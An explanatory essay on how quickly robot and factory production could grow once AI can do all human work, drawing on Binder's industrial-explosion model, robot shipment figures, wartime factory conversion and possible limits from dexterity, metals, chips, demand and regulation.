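The size of the initial investment has surprisingly little effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler model from Part 2, a self-reproducing sector that receives 13% of the economy's output as investment each year doubles total output in about five years. With 0.1%, it takes about 12 years. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because most of the sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

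If electricity fairly represents total output, Binder's path counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, since output doubles within four years well before it first doubles within one. It is too gradual for a hard takeoff, even though it starts only once AI can do all human work. The path is also close to a best case, because a planner directs all investment towards growth from the first day and robot factories need no trial period. Real investors would hesitate and make mistakes, but they might also start building before AI could do everything.

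### Today's robots and factories

The world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics report *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots in 2025, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029, so it isn't forecasting an industrial explosion.

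Most industrial robots are arms that repeat programmed movements. Humanoid robots, which might take over a wider range of jobs, are multiplying much faster from a tiny base. Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reports that makers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two:

- TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100.
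- Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000.
- Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000.
- 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000.

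Counterpoint Research has since counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, for a total of over 38,000 in nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the year, about four times the 2025 figure. If shipments kept quadrupling every year, they would reach nearly 13 million in 2030. But only 13% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026, or about 2,900 by Counterpoint's count, were for manufacturing.

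Some factories already run for long periods with nobody inside, but attempts to extend this to more varied work have gone badly. Elon Musk admitted in 2018 that automating so much of Tesla's Model 3 production had been a mistake. Adidas announced in 2019 that it would close its two highly automated shoe factories, one in Germany and one in the United States. Engineers have to plan a conventional robot's every movement in advance, so small variations in the parts or the product cause trouble. An AI that could notice and fix problems as they arose would remove much of this difficulty, so these failures are better evidence about today's robots than about factories run by human-level AI.

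Better AI can't shorten every delay. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and specialised machinery can take over a year to arrive. TSMC started building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and didn't begin mass production there until late 2024. American power projects completed in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid about five years earlier.

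Binder leaves out delays from backlogs, such as those for turbines and transformers, because an economy can shorten them by building more capacity. The version with AI-managed construction also leaves out all permitting time. These omissions are reasonable for estimating the highest possible long-run rate. But a company that needed a transformer a week after a breakthrough would still have to wait its turn, so the first year would be slower than the model implies.

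### Converting the factories that exist

A company could expand faster by converting old factories instead of building new ones. The best evidence of how fast this can happen comes from the Second World War. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, or four doublings in four years. The government paid for much of the new plant and equipment and stopped the production of civilian cars in early 1942, which freed factories and skilled workers. Even so, Ford's new bomber plant at Willow Run took about three years from the start of construction to reach one aircraft an hour.

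While aircraft production grew 16-fold, the American economy as a whole less than doubled. A country can expand one industry very quickly by taking resources from the others, but it can't expand all of them this way. Part 2 of Binder's series similarly finds that reusing existing buildings and equipment would make electricity production double at most a few months sooner, even if builders could recover most of their value. Much of that capital is housing, and people are still using most of the rest.

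Conversion would help much more with robots, which need parts similar to those in cars. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder notes that Tesla talks of converting a car production line to make a million humanoid robots a year, though it missed its target of ten thousand for 2025. The world's car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If a robot took up as much factory capacity as a car, converting a twentieth of the industry would yield 4.5 million robots a year. Epoch AI examined the supply of parts and reached a similar estimate, that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged.

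A robot company could also order parts, or whole robots, from contract manufacturers, as Yudkowsky imagined an AI doing. One company could grow much faster this way than by building its own factories. It wouldn't help if every company tried it at once, because they would all be competing for the same motors and machine tools. Many parts come from small firms, and CUNY's *Silicon Valley sees America's factories as AI's next proving ground* (2026) reports that these firms are slower to automate because they struggle with the upfront cost.

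### Robots without human hands

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will learn human dexterity. A person's hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and current robots aren't designed to match them. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* notes that industrial robots can already weld, drill and lift heavy parts, but can't do jobs that need particular dexterity. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of progress also depends partly on high-quality training data, which robots can't simply download from the internet.

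Binder replies that an automated economy wouldn't need human-like hands for most of its work. Part 5 breaks the jobs in heavy industry into tasks. More than half of these tasks either would be unnecessary without human workers or, like paperwork, need no body. Another 6% involve operating vehicles and other machines, and 8% involve reading instruments or inspecting things. Only the remaining 33% need movement and dexterity, and half of that work takes place in factories, where engineers can redesign the process to suit machines, for example by building a screwdriver into a robot's arm.

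Binder also points out that people who have lost their hands farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and give almost no sense of touch. This is a good reason to think simple grippers can do far more than they do now. But it doesn't show that a robot could do such work quickly and reliably, and Binder hasn't checked construction work task by task. Binder guesses that even with human-level AI, a few per cent of tasks would be beyond today's machines, especially routing flexible cables and working by feel in places nobody can see.

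A few tasks that machines couldn't do wouldn't stop growth immediately, because people who had lost other jobs could do them. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers, the same limit as in the weak-link table. Reaching that limit would take more than six years on Binder's start-up path, even without construction delays, and engineers could use that time to automate the remaining tasks. This assumes that people could learn very different jobs, such as an accountant learning to repair industrial wiring, though an AI could give them step-by-step instructions.

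### Metals, chips and demand

Metals seem unlikely to hold back the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its costs would have little effect on total costs. Copper is the most worrying metal. Part 1 estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with about 0.5% today, and would need over three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, although the parts would be bulkier.

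In the comments on the Alignment Forum's copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, one participant argued that raw materials had never limited growth before, so there was no particular reason to expect them to now. Another replied that the economy had grown only 10,000- to 100,000-fold in the past 10,000 years. Past growth therefore gives reason to expect that raw materials won't limit the next tenfold increase, but less reason to expect the same of growth well beyond it.

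Chips may be a more serious limit. One reader of Part 1 thought that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be difficult with current technology, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build extra chip factories well in advance. But Binder admitted that the model could be missing a bottleneck within a broader industry. The reader's point also seems stronger for the early years, before anyone has had time to build those extra factories.

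Another reader asked who would buy all this output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, so demand could support over three doublings. After that, growth might depend on governments or companies competing for power, since an arms race has no natural limit.

### Permission to build

Governments could prevent much of this expansion. A robot factory needs land, power and usually a permit, so officials can't easily overlook it. Binder thinks regulation would slow the expansion but not stop it, because any country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer than those that didn't. If the United States refused, China would gain a far larger industrial base. This argument is strong for the long run, but in the short run the few countries that make advanced chips or machine tools could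 hold the others back by refusing to sell them.

The forum user Vasco Grilo objects that these calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The objection appears in Grilo's introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. It is fair, because an input-output table can't show whether people will invest, consent or cooperate.

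Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A few years may matter little when estimating the date by which factories transform the economy, but they can make the difference between a hard takeoff and a soft one.
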